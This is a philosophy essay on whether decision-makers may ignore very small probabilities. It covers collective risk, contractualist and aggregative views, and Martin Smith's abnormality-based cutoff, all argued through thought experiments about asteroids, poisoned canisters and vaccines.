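### Counting what everyone could do together

Kosonen argues that a defender of cutoffs who wants to avoid these results needs a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making. It says that agents should take other people's choices into account and consider whether together they have a non-negligible probability of making a difference. She offers two readings of the principle.

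On the first, everyone adopts a cutoff low enough to prevent each-we dilemmas, and lowers it further if one arises anyway. The 200 strangers would need a cutoff of no more than 1 in 20,000. If eight billion people each contributed one piece to the same risk, they would need a cutoff of about 1 in 80 trillion to keep the total below 1 in 10,000. With Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion, each of them could contribute about 25 pieces before the total reached that level.

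On the second reading, the agents keep their cutoff but apply it to the total probability from all their choices. If that total is above the cutoff, none of them may ignore their own piece. The strangers' total is 1 in 100, so each must give full weight to his 1 in 20,000 and should refuse the penny if he values the man's life at more than $200. Each reasons as if he faced everyone's choices himself, one after another.

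These readings differ most when the pieces depend on a single fact. Kosonen imagines a googolplex of agents (1 followed by a googol of zeros) who all face the same mugger. He either has magical powers or doesn't, so if all of them pay, the chance that anyone receives the happy days is no larger than if one of them pays. On the second reading, the total is still negligible and they should all keep their money. On the first, that chance may now exceed the cutoff of someone who has lowered hers because of the asteroid.

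Correlation also matters to the operators. If all 100,000 defence systems use one guidance program, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance of working, together they have only that chance of success, and the cutoff allows everyone to stay at home. The chances are also correlated if each agent meets a different mugger, because every mugger's claim depends on magic existing. If that is nearly impossible, adding muggers raises the total chance very little.

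### Why should one operator care about the total?

Collective Difference-Making would give the right answer in the Asteroid case, but its defenders must explain why a chance that belongs to 100,000 people together affects what one of them should do, when her own chance is too small to count.

One answer is that groups have reasons for action, which their members can inherit. Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, argues for such reasons with a case from Allan Gibbard. Two people each choose A or B. In one version, everyone in a group of a million is saved if both choose B, a hundred are saved if both choose A, and all die if the choices differ. Together, they should clearly choose B. But if one of them will choose A whatever the other does, the other should choose A too, because otherwise nobody survives. Dietz concludes that a person has a group-based reason to do their part only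 if the group will act in that way when they do. An operator whose colleagues all stay at home would therefore have no group-based reason to launch.

Another difficulty arises even if the others do launch. Dietz argues that our collective reasons to do good never change what one person ought to do, at least if the others would agree to the alternatives. If the good result depends on me, I already have my own reason to bring it about, and adding the collective reason would count the same good twice. If it doesn't depend on me, it will happen whatever I do, so it gives me no more reason to choose one option than another.

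Dietz mostly sets uncertainty aside, so someone with a cutoff may still be able to appeal to the group's reason. An operator who has ignored her own reason because her risk was too improbable has nothing to count twice. But she would need to know how strong her share of the group's reason is, and Dietz leaves that open. If the 200 strangers divide their reason to avoid a 1 in 100 risk equally, each gets the weight of a 1 in 20,000 risk, exactly as under expected value. If each inherits all of it, each must weigh his penny against the full 1 in 100 risk, which is 200 times as demanding.

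Dietz's approach is more promising for harms. If two people shoot someone and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter makes a difference, but together they kill him. Their reason not to kill him together is distinct from each person's own reason not to kill, so Dietz thinks it can affect what each of them should do. The strangers might have a reason of this kind, but only if such reasons apply to imposing a risk as well as to killing, and to people who have made no agreement. Dietz doesn't settle whether they do.

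Jedenheim Edling (2019), in *Dietz on Group-Based Reasons*, objects to Dietz's principle using a similar shooting. Suppose you are going to shoot the victim and I am not. The outcome is worse than if neither of us shot, so we have a reason against this combined behaviour. Since we will behave that way if I refrain, the principle gives me a reason against refraining. That seems wrong, even if an equal reason against shooting cancels it. The principle would likewise give a stranger a reason against refusing to open a canister while 199 others open theirs.

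### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, offers a justification that doesn't require groups to have reasons. She rejects the assumption that an act can help to bring about an outcome only if it makes a difference to it. Many people vote because they think their vote helps to elect a candidate, even though they don't expect it to decide the result. Her view might suit a defender of cutoffs, because she also thinks that some chances of making a difference are so small that, for practical purposes, the act won't make one.

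In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) sets out when an act of a given type can help bring about an outcome on this account. It must be possible that the outcome will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act that way, and also possible that it will occur at least partly because enough people do. Bailing water out of a sinking ship meets both conditions, unless infallible pumps will start in time whatever the passengers do.

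Taken literally, both conditions hold in the Asteroid case. Kosonen still doubts that Nefsky would apply the account there, because Nefsky wrote in an earlier paper that it isn't collective harm when each person has a tiny chance of triggering the result, whatever others do. The restriction seems sensible. Every vote for the winner is part of the winning total, but a missile that misses contributes nothing to stopping the asteroid, and the 199 harmless canisters contribute nothing to the man's death. The defender would need to show that an act can help by contributing to a probability.

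Nefsky also thinks the resulting duty is imperfect, meaning that people must contribute enough of the time but needn't contribute on any particular occasion. That may be right about driving and flying. But if there is only one asteroid, every operator can treat this launch as one of the occasions she may skip.

Asker argues that the account fails by the standards Nefsky applies to rival views, including that a reason to contribute should be weighty enough to outweigh a minor inconvenience and that the account should cover the whole range of relevant cases. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, sets a stricter condition for a duty to contribute: the individual must be able to raise the outcome's probability "to an appropriate extent". If 1 in 20,000 isn't an appropriate extent, the operators again have no duty to contribute.

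### Following the best rule, or reading the evidence

Rule-consequentialists hold that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A rule of launching at asteroids presumably has better results than a rule of leaving them alone. But rule-consequentialists have to explain why an agent should follow the best rule when others don't. In Gibbard's case, if the rule requires B and you choose A, my obedience kills the hundred people we could have saved. An operator who launches alone does less damage, wasting $1,000 on a 1 in 20,000 chance, but she still needs a reason to launch.

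Evidential decision theory gives her a reason to launch if the operators think alike. On this theory, the best act is the one with the best expected results, assuming you choose it, even if the act doesn't cause those results. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. Suppose launching would make an operator one percentage point more confident that everyone else will launch, where otherwise nobody would. The Earth's chance of survival is then about 1 in 100 higher assuming she launches, which is far above the cutoff. A stranger outside the man's door could reason in the same way. If refusing would make the stranger one percentage point more confident that the other 199 will refuse too, the man's risk is about 1 in 6,700 lower assuming the stranger refuses, so the difference counts.

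This result requires some correlation, though only a little. He has no such evidence about strangers who decided last week for unrelated reasons. The defender must also persuade people that evidence about what others do matters even when their own choice doesn't influence what those others do. Kosonen reports an argument by MacAskill and colleagues that altruists who are unsure which decision theory is true should generally follow evidential decision theory, because correlated choosers raise the stakes if it is true. Someone with a cutoff can use that argument only if the probability that evidential decision theory is true exceeds the cutoff.

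### Who belongs to the group?

To add up everyone's choices, an agent has to know whose choices to include. Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, intelligent aliens and AI count. An evidential decision theorist can count agents in proportion to how similar they are to her. An agent could instead count only those engaged in a common project. That would include the 100,000 operators if they see themselves as defending the Earth together, but perhaps not 200 strangers who each want a penny.

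Kosonen's second asteroid case shows what happens if the group is too small. An asteroid is heading for each of 100,000 planets, and each planet has one defence system with a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If everyone launches, about five planets survive on average, and the chance that at least one does is 99.3%. If each operator considers only her own planet, nobody launches and every planet is hit.

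If she counts the distant operators, she violates Separability, because her choice then depends on planets she can't affect. She should launch if there are 100,000 such planets and do nothing if hers is the only one. This dependence is less strange in the original case, where the other operators are trying to stop the same asteroid. Counting a wider group of agents avoids more each-we dilemmas but violates Separability more often. In a large enough universe, an agent who counts everyone might never be able to ignore a small probability.

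She also has to estimate how many other people face such choices, which seems close to impossible. Kosonen notices that the reasoning is circular, since ignoring small chances and taking them seriously each justify themselves. Suppose there is a tiny probability that countless agents face very small chances. If an agent ignores that possibility, the group she considers is small, and she is right to ignore small chances. If she takes it seriously, the group is enormous, and she is right not to ignore small chances.

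Kosonen leaves several details open, including whether other agents need only face similar choices or whether enough of them must also refuse to ignore small chances. In the Asteroid case, the answer determines whether someone should launch when she knows the other 99,999 won't. Agents may also disagree about the probabilities. An operator who thinks the systems fail independently will estimate a 99.3% chance of success, while a colleague who suspects a common fault in the guidance program may estimate almost no chance.

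### Is a collective chance a reason for anyone?

Kosonen doesn't think she has to solve these problems, because she uses the dilemma to answer an argument against longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally. On her figures, giving $10,000 to AI safety lowers the chance of extinction this century by about 1 in 10 billion, so a donor with a cutoff might ignore the chance that the gift makes a difference. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she calls this argument the strongest of the three she considers. She replies that if other people's choices should be counted, donors together have a non-negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe, and if they shouldn't, cutoffs lead to each-we dilemmas and are implausible.

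Whether the reduction in risk is negligible depends on the cutoff. Kosonen estimates that $1 billion would lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000. She calls this estimate conservative because it assumes a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from AI over a hundred years. She also cites a median expert estimate of 5%, which has no time limit. With that figure, the same calculation gives 1 in 2,000, which is above Buffon's cutoff.

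A commenter beneath *Summary* questions whether a consequentialist should consider the collective chance at all. A utilitarian, for example, ranks her options by how likely each is to lead to various levels of welfare. Unless she can influence the other operators, the chance that 100,000 of them would succeed together doesn't belong to any of her options. Considering it would mean evaluating options she doesn't have, which seems to require reasons that aren't about welfare. The commenter allows that rule utilitarianism and evidential decision theory are compatible with utilitarianism, but asks why anyone should care what would happen if everybody followed a procedure, since nobody can choose it for everybody.

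This is a serious objection to Collective Difference-Making, but it doesn't make the cutoff more attractive. The commenter thinks ignoring small differences in probability could still be wrong for other reasons. An act-consequentialist without a cutoff doesn't need the collective chance, because she gives her own 1 in 20,000 its full weight and launches. One who accepts both the cutoff and the comment has to stay at home, even though she knows everyone who reasons as she does will do the same.

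## Can near-certain deaths become negligible by being spread over many people?

In the cases of the asteroid operators and the strangers with canisters, the risk was divided among many agents. Dividing a risk among the people who bear it is simpler, because one person can do it with one act.

Suppose a million people are each alone in a sealed room with a canister. Each canister has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of holding lethal gas, and one lever opens them all. If an operator pulls the lever, each person gets a penny. About 50 people will die, and the chance that nobody dies is less than one in a billion billion. The pennies come to $10,000, or $200 per death. Yet if risks below 1 in 10,000 are treated as negligible, nobody faces a risk large enough to count.

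An operator who adds up the risks will leave the lever alone, but some moral views reject adding up harms across people. The best known is contractualism, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this view, an act is right if and only if the agent can justify it to each person, and only a person's own reasons count as objections. Nobody can object on behalf of a group, or because the total outcome is worse. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) shows the appeal of this view with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Ann's objection to dying is stronger than anyone's objection to a headache, so we should save her, however many people would get headaches.

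When nobody knows how an act will turn out, a natural extension is to weight each person's objection by that person's chance of harm. A man whose canister is certain to be lethal then has an objection of full strength, and no number of pennies for other people can outweigh it. Someone in one of the million rooms has an objection 1/20,000 as strong. If she values her life at more than $200, her objection still outweighs a penny, so the operator may not pull the lever. A cutoff that ignores risks this small reduces her objection to nothing. The operator may then kill about 50 people for pennies, although he may not kill the one man for the same reward.

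### What each person could expect beforehand

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging an act by each person's prospects before anyone performs it, which philosophers call the ex ante view. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of these vaccines:

| | What each child faces | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Certain survival, with one leg permanently paralysed | 0 |
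| Vaccine 2 | A 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 |
| Vaccine 3 | Certain death for 1,000 known children, full health for the rest | 1,000 |

Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. In his main argument, he considers one child at a time. Suppose, using Rüger's figures, that full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain and vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each child that we chose what was in their interest at the time. Frick concludes that contractualists should accept the Ex Ante Pareto principle: if one option gives every person higher expected utility than every other option, we should choose it.

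This is a strong case for accepting a thousand deaths, because each child gets something worth the risk. A cutoff would allow deaths even when no child gets a benefit worth the risk. Suppose vaccine 2 fails for only 1 child in 20,000, and the safe vaccine causes nothing worse than a sore arm. On Ann's scale, the risk of death is a loss of 0.0005 units. If the sore arm is a smaller loss, Frick's view implies that she should have the safe vaccine. But a cutoff above 1 in 20,000 gives her chance of dying no weight, so vaccine 2 counts as better for her and for every other child. About 50 children would then die so that the rest could avoid a sore arm.

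Even without a cutoff, spreading a risk matters when the alternative is a concentrated risk to someone else. Suppose the operator must either kill the one man or pull the lever on the million rooms. On the ex ante view, the man's objection is 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's, so the operator should spare him, and about 50 people die instead of one. With a billion rooms, about 50,000 die, and the operator should still spare him. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar considers a man with a 1 in 2 chance of death and a crowd whose members each have a 1 in 10 million chance. Lazar calls it obviously wrong to always protect the man, however large the crowd.

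A right that applies only to risks above a threshold leads to the same preference. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, discusses the philosopher David McCarthy's case of someone who has to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a shared pond gives one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Dumping it in a river gives each of a million people downstream a 1 in a million chance, so the chance that it harms someone is about 63%. If the threshold lies between the two individual risks, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights, which makes the river the better choice. McCarthy drops the threshold and holds that any risk, however slight, infringes a right, though good enough reasons can justify the infringement. Smith points out that making toast would then infringe the neighbours' rights, since it carries a tiny risk of burning down their homes.

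### When nobody knows the names

The ex ante view also makes the verdict depend heavily on what the agent knows. Suppose exactly 50 of the million canisters are lethal. If the operator has a list of the rooms, 50 people face certain death, and he can't justify pulling the lever to them. If he never had the list, everyone in the rooms again faces a 1 in 20,000 chance of death, and with a cutoff nobody has an objection, even though the same 50 people die.

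Rüger argues that this is a mistake. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will crack and disfigure the hostages. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, disfigurement leaves them at 9.5. If you say nothing, everyone dies. When you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her. But if the boxes are opaque, you can't tell who is in which, and each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view therefore requires you to let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should change what you ought to do.

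Frick considers a related case, in which a very expensive test would show which children a vaccine will fail. He thinks we may give the vaccine without testing, because there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to learn more about each child. On this view, people sensibly can't avoid objections by refusing to look at a readily available list of the victims. But the view doesn't help when nobody can find out who will die.

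He also restricts the view with a decomposition test. Roughly, an act with several stages is permissible only if each stage would be justifiable to everyone as a separate act, given what the agent could know by then. The test rules out, for example, selecting a few people by lottery and performing fatal medical experiments on them for everyone else's benefit. The scheme might improve everyone's prospects before the lottery, but nobody could justify the experiments to the people selected.

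Whether the lever passes Frick's test depends on how it kills. If it starts a machine that draws 50 names and gasses those people, the second stage is unjustifiable, so the operator may not pull the lever even though he acts only once. If each canister turns lethal through an unpredictable chemical reaction, no stage requires anyone to act against a known victim. The operator can then rely on each person's risk beforehand, and nobody has an objection once he applies the cutoff. Factory smoke that gives each of a million people a 1 in 20,000 chance of fatal cancer would pass for the same reason. The test makes it harder to disguise the choice of victims as a lottery, but the number of deaths doesn't affect the result.

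The victims may also want compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why people harmed by useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. An operator with a cutoff is even less able to explain why the 50 families should be compensated, since on his view the people who died had nothing to object to.

### Judging by what actually happens to people

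Scanlon originally took the ex post view instead, though he has since changed his position and credits Frick's work. On this view, we assess an act by the objections people will have in the outcomes it may produce, even if nobody can yet name those people. Somebody in the million rooms will almost certainly die for a penny, so the operator may not pull the lever. A cutoff on each person's risk makes no difference here, because the objection comes from whoever dies, not from a person with a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying.

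However, if only the strongest objection counts, this view gives no reason to prefer one death to 50, because the man who would certainly die and the victims in the rooms all have equally strong objections. The ex post view would also imply that we should reject vaccine 2 in favour of paralysing a million children, because at least one child will almost certainly die from vaccine 2.

It could also prohibit much of ordinary life. Lazar mentions trees planted beside highways for their looks, though one of them will probably contribute to a fatal crash in the long run. Some of the people who take a painkiller for a minor headache and then drive will suffer a rare side effect, lose control and hurt somebody. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried argues that many contractualist principles are really forms of aggregation. She says the others work only in a handful of odd cases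 and would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary conduct that puts others at some risk.

Lazar's version of the ex post view weights each possible victim's objection by the probability of the outcome in which it arises. A 1 in 100,000 chance of one death can then be worth taking to prevent enough headaches. But a policy that combines 100,000 such choices carries one expected death, and a person would have to put up with a headache to prevent that. The policy is therefore wrong, although each choice in it would be permissible alone. So the problem of dividing a risk by act arises again, even without a cutoff. A defender could say that a series is permissible whenever each act in it is, while a single act with the same total risk is not. Lazar thinks this is an option, though a stretch.

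Walen (2020) argues in *Risks and weak aggregation* that it is a mistake to use one model of risk for every case. Sometimes people whose interests might conflict once the outcome is known have a duty to waive their claims for the sake of the others, and Walen thinks we should then judge by people's prospects beforehand. That might explain why we may plant trees beside highways or vaccinate a population, but it is hard to believe that 50 people have a duty to give up their lives so that everyone else can have a penny.

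### Letting some harms add up

Most people who would save Ann from death rather than prevent headaches would also let one person die to save a hundred others. Partial aggregation, which Lazar calls limited aggregation, allows us to add up harms only when they are serious enough compared with the harm on the other side. Lazar decides which harms are serious enough by asking what a person would be morally required to give up to save a stranger's life. You would have to suffer a headache but not lose your legs, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death and headaches can't.

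To extend this to risk, Lazar combines the two ways of judging. His principle compares one person's prospects beforehand with the outcomes other people may suffer, weighted by probability and added together. He motivates it with two terrorist attacks, one in a subway station and one in an airport lounge. Each would kill 100 people on average, but more people pass through the subway, so each person there faces a lower risk. Lazar thinks the risk you must bear to prevent an attack depends on the 100 expected deaths, and hardly at all on how many people share the danger.

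Lazar's first version of the principle still gives some protection to a person who faces a concentrated risk. If the operator must either kill the one man or pull the lever on the million rooms, the man keeps his claim unless so many deaths are at stake that he would be obliged to give up his life to prevent them. Lazar doesn't know whether that happens at 10, 100 or 1,000 expected deaths, so the operator may have to accept 50 expected deaths to spare one man. Under Lazar's preferred version, the operator should spare the million rooms, because relevant harms to others override the man's claim as soon as they outweigh it, and 50 expected deaths outweigh one.

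Spreading a risk still matters under this principle when the benefits are trivial. No number of headaches justifies exposing one man to a 90% chance of death. But suppose 10,000 people would each face a 1 in 10,000 chance. Lazar thinks each of them would have to accept that risk to prevent, say, nine million headaches, so none of them has a claim that blocks the choice. The headache sufferers have no such claim either, because each would have to put up with a headache to prevent one expected death. We may then choose the option with the better expected total, and enough headaches can outweigh the death. Lazar accepts this because he thinks we must be able to justify roads and trees. Unlike someone with a cutoff, he still counts the expected death in full, so a million pennies wouldn't justify the 50 deaths in the rooms.

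Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no adequate partially aggregative view is possible. A simple case shows the general difficulty. Suppose 20,000 people each have a canister in their room, exactly one canister is lethal, and opening any canister cures a large crowd of migraines. If someone decides about one room at a time, without learning what happened in the others, they weigh a 1 in 20,000 chance of a death against a crowd's migraines each time, and a large enough crowd justifies opening the canister. Once every canister is open, one person has certainly died to prevent migraines, which partial aggregation was supposed to forbid. Lazar's principle treats opening the canisters one by one the same as pulling a single lever that opens them all, but only by permitting both.

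Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same arguments apply in cases without risk, so the conflict is between partial aggregation and some principles about choices over time. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they conflict with intuitions about cases in which options are roughly equal or people are permitted to favour their own interests. Kosonen also discusses the idea that several acts together can have a different value from the sum of their separate values, and mentions Victor Tadros's work on limited aggregation and risk. If the idea is right, a series of acts can be wrong even though each act is permissible. Defenders of whole-policy evaluation can say the same about negligible risks, but in the million rooms the operator performs only one act, so there is no series to judge.

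Suppose the only change is that the deaths are linked, because one shared fault, with a probability of 1 in 20,000, decides whether all the canisters in the million rooms are lethal. Either everyone in those rooms dies or nobody does, and the expected number of deaths is still 50. Francis argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that we should sometimes prevent a small risk that many people will suffer a serious harm rather than save a few people who would certainly suffer the same harm. This conflicts with the most popular versions of both the ex ante and the ex post views. On Francis's view, it could be right to protect the million rooms even if the one man then dies.

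### Better for each person and worse overall

In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021), Kosonen concludes that people who use cutoffs should give up Ex Ante Pareto. The paper responds to Jacob Nebel's argument for Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent lives.

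Nebel begins with a couple who can conceive only one possible child, Sally. They can give her either a tiny chance of a wonderful life, with no life otherwise, or the certainty of a life barely worth living. Nebel argues that certainty is better for Sally if the chance is small enough. He then argues that whatever is better for each person who might exist is better overall, at least where there is no risk of inequality. If this is true for one person, he says, adding another for whom the same option is better can't reverse the ranking, so it must be true for any number of people.

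Kosonen accepts the claim about Sally, since a cutoff removes her tiny chance of a wonderful life, but rejects the step from one person to many. Suppose each couple's chance is 1 in a million, the chances are independent, and the cutoff is 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one wonderful life is then just below the cutoff with 100 couples and just above it with 101. Kosonen assumes that any chance of a wonderful life that is large enough to count is better than any number of lives barely worth living. Adding the 101st couple therefore reverses the overall ranking, although the certain option is still better for each of the 101 children. Someone who adds up welfare can face the same reversal if a wonderful life is worth more than about a million lives barely worth living.

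The mismatch also appears with harms, as in Celebratory Gunfire. Kosonen says that if we keep Ex Ante Pareto alongside a cutoff, we would permit arbitrarily severe harms for little or no benefit. The severity has no limit because each person's chance of the harm has zero weight. In the lever case, even if the gas caused years of torture before death, a penny would still be the only thing that counted.

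Giving up Ex Ante Pareto lets the operator refuse to pull the lever because the result would be worse overall, even though pulling it would be better for everyone by the theory's own standard. Kosonen accepts this consequence of using cutoffs. She thinks Sally's parents may choose what is best for Sally, even if the world would be worse if many other parents did the same.

Contractualists can't follow her here, because they don't recognise an objection that belongs to nobody in particular. They also lose Frick's argument from the single child if they reject Ex Ante Pareto. A contractualist with a cutoff has to permit pulling the lever or look for an objection in the outcome, as the ex post view does. A contractualist without a cutoff can say that each person's 1 in 20,000 risk outweighs a penny.

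Tail Discounting doesn't remove the mismatch either. If each person affected ranks changes from a baseline and ignores the worst 1 in 10,000 of the possibilities, they ignore their whole chance of dying, so they all want the lever pulled. If the operator ranks outcomes by the number of deaths and ignores the best and worst 1 in 10,000, the average of the rest is still about 50 deaths, so he refuses to pull it.

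### A cutoff on the chance that anyone dies

The obvious repair is to compare the cutoff with the chance that anyone dies, instead of each person's own chance. The lever is then far above it. Nothing is gained by applying both tests, because the chance that somebody dies is never smaller than any one person's chance. But the repair makes the permitted individual risk extremely small as the number of people grows. With independent risks and a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the limits are approximately:

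| People at risk | Highest risk to each person that the cutoff ignores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

Almost any activity in a large population exceeds these limits. Suppose making toast has a 1 in a billion chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If a million households make toast every morning, the chance of a death is 1 in 1,000 each day, ten times the cutoff. At the risk per trip assumed earlier, a million car trips have about a 9.5% chance of killing a pedestrian.

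Someone who weighs costs against benefits can accept this. A city can count the deaths from driving and decide that driving is still worth it, though the cutoff then plays no part in the decision. For an absolutist, or a contractualist who judges by outcomes, it brings back the paralysis the cutoff was supposed to prevent. Governments could not build roads or pay for headache treatment if the money could save a life instead.

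The city could judge each household or trip separately, which would put every risk back below the cutoff. It would then have to explain why it adds up risks across people but not across trips. It must also decide whose deaths to include. In Lundgren and Stefánsson's example, dividing a country into towns is enough to make a near-certain death negligible again.

A cutoff on the chance that anyone dies also fails when everyone would die together. With the shared fault, the chance that the lever kills anyone is below the cutoff, so the operator may pull it for a penny each, even though this risks a million lives. A cutoff on expected deaths would treat this lever like the original one, but it would bring back Pascal's mugging.

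## Would a cutoff based on abnormality resist division?

All the repairs so far measure a risk by its probability, which shrinks when someone divides the risk. Martin Smith, the philosopher who devised the asbestos example, instead thinks a chooser may ignore a harm if it would be abnormal enough, meaning that its occurrence would call for a special explanation.

Suppose you hold three of a kind at poker, and a friend says that your opponent wouldn't normally have a better hand. The friend means only that better hands are rare. If your opponent has one, there is nothing to explain. But if the friend says that the bus home doesn't normally take more than 20 minutes, the friend also means that something would have to go wrong for it to take longer, such as a breakdown or roadworks. The slow bus is abnormal in Smith's sense because it would need an explanation of this kind, which the better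 hand would not.

Suppose someone draws a ticket from a barrel containing one marked ticket and many blanks, and an innocent person is put to death if the marked ticket is drawn. With enough blanks, the chance of a death is smaller than on a short drive to the pharmacy, so any probability cutoff that lets you ignore the risk of the drive lets you ignore the lottery too. Yet many people would make the drive to fetch a friend's painkillers but would refuse to hold the lottery to get them. Smith thinks this preference makes sense. A fatal crash on a short, familiar drive would need explaining. Perhaps the brakes failed, or someone ran into the road. Drawing the marked ticket would need no such explanation, because some ticket had to be drawn and each was equally likely.

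Smith calls this kind of risk normic risk. He doesn't want it to replace probability, and Ebert, Smith and Durbach had already argued for keeping both conceptions.

### Why dividing the harm doesn't help

Smith gives each possibility a whole-number rank. The most normal possibilities have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. The ranks follow different rules from probabilities:

| | Probability | Abnormality rank |
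|---|---|---|
| Something that must happen | 1 | 0 |
| Something impossible | 0 | Infinite |
| Either of two mutually exclusive outcomes | The sum of the two | The lower of the two |

The answer depends on the last row. To explain why "this or that" happened, we only need to explain whichever of the two happened, so the combination needs only as much explanation as its less abnormal part.

Suppose a chooser may ignore any outcome with a rank above t. The rank of a harm is the lowest rank among its pieces, so however she divides a harm with a rank of t or less, at least one piece still counts. She also can't make negligible harms count by joining them, because if every piece ranks above t, so does the whole. The earlier proof that no cutoff survives division doesn't apply, because it assumed that the weights of the pieces add up to the weight of the whole, which isn't true here.

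This rule settles the case of the man with the canisters. One of the 20,000 canisters must be the lethal one, so "canister 1 is lethal, or canister 2 is lethal, and so on" has rank 0. It is no more normal for one canister to be lethal than for any other, so each of these possibilities has the same rank, which must also be 0. He therefore has to count the chance of dying from a single canister, and he would have to count it even if there were 20 billion. Each opening has to be counted whether he opens the canisters one at a time, a timer opens one a day, or 200 strangers open one each.

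Dividing a risk into shorter periods fails for the same reason. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines someone who walks into a quarantine ward without protection and has an 80% chance of catching the disease within an hour. The chance of catching it in any particular second is about 1 in 4,500 on average. But an infection in any given second would need no special explanation, so the cutoff doesn't let the visitor ignore the risk in any of them. Full protective equipment could change this, because an infection would then suggest a fault in the equipment.

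How the outcomes are described still matters a little. "The man dies in the room" has rank 0 because of the gas. If he divides it into "the gas kills him" and "the ceiling falls on him", he may be able to ignore the ceiling, which he previously had to count. But once every part of each outcome has the same rank, dividing the outcomes further changes nothing, and Smith proves that every decision problem has a description of this kind. Smith contrasts this with a proposal by Chad Lee-Stronach, which ignores an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the most likely one. Under that proposal some outcome always counts, but finer descriptions can keep changing the verdict.

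### Two measures with two jobs

In Smith's theory, abnormality determines which outcomes count and probability determines how much they count. The chooser removes every outcome that ranks above t, then rescales and averages the rest as under Naive Discounting:

value of A = Σ Pr(O | A and nothing too abnormal happens) × u(O)

Here, u(O) is the value of outcome O. In the asbestos case, neither kind of asbestos is more abnormal than the other, so the householder can't ignore both. Smith also applies the theory to a version of Pascal's mugging in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if you refuse. Only an extraordinary story could explain how this man came to control nuclear weapons, so you may ignore the threat however many deaths he mentions.

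Smith says "may" deliberately. The chooser is permitted but not required to ignore abnormal outcomes, so she can always use ordinary expected value instead.

Smith also uses the theory to defend giving some values absolute priority. Making a death infinitely bad would forbid the drive to the pharmacy, and it would make a medicine with a 20% chance of killing the patient exactly as bad as one with a 1% chance. Smith instead follows Lee-Stronach in giving each outcome two numbers, the second of which matters only if the first numbers are equal. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1), so one death is worse than any number of headaches. A 1% chance of death, at (−0.01, 0), is still better than a 20% chance, at (−0.2, 0).

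This doesn't yet allow the drive to the pharmacy, because any chance of killing someone makes the first number negative. The cutoff removes the fatal crash as too abnormal, so the drive scores (0, 0), which beats leaving the friend with a headache. Suppose 10 pills in a pile of 10 million are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. Giving the friend one at random scores (−0.000001, 0), which is worse than the headache, so Smith's theory forbids it. The theory would still forbid it if only one pill in a billion were poisoned.

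So an absolutist is allowed to take a drive with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, but not to give someone a pill with a 1 in a billion chance of killing them. Smith thinks this is the right result. Critics can reply that the outcome is the same for whoever dies, and that a friend who understood the numbers would rather take the pill than have a bystander run a hundred times the risk. The theory may also forbid too much. If all we know about a headache pill is that it kills one user in a billion, the death looks more like drawing the marked ticket than like a car crash. An absolutist would then have to leave the headache untreated, which is close to the paralysis Huemer expected of such theories.

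### Three objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson

Lundgren and Stefánsson's example of cancer-causing playground paint, which they used against probability cutoffs, is also a problem for cutoffs based on abnormality. If the paint harms only children with a very abnormal condition, a chooser who ignores that possibility will rank the paint equal to a harmless one, even though the harmless one dominates it.

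Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* offers two replies. One is to accept the result, since if it is legitimate to ignore a state, it is legitimate to treat options that differ only in that state as equal. The other is to break ties using full expected value, so that a dominated option can never win. Tie-breaking works better here than it did for the probability rules, which could ignore different states for different options or comparisons. If the chooser applies the abnormality cutoff to sufficiently fine states, she ignores the same states whatever options she compares.

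The tiebreaker doesn't help if the dangerous paint is a cent cheaper, and choices can still violate stochastic dominance. Suppose one ticket pays $1,000 if a random draw succeeds, and another pays $2,000 if a carefully tested machine breaks down. Each event has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The second ticket gives the same chance of more money, but if the breakdown is abnormal enough to ignore, the chooser may value that ticket at nothing and the first at a dollar. Anyone who ranks prospects only by their payoffs and probabilities will find this irrational, but Smith's theory is based on the idea that the source of a chance can matter too.

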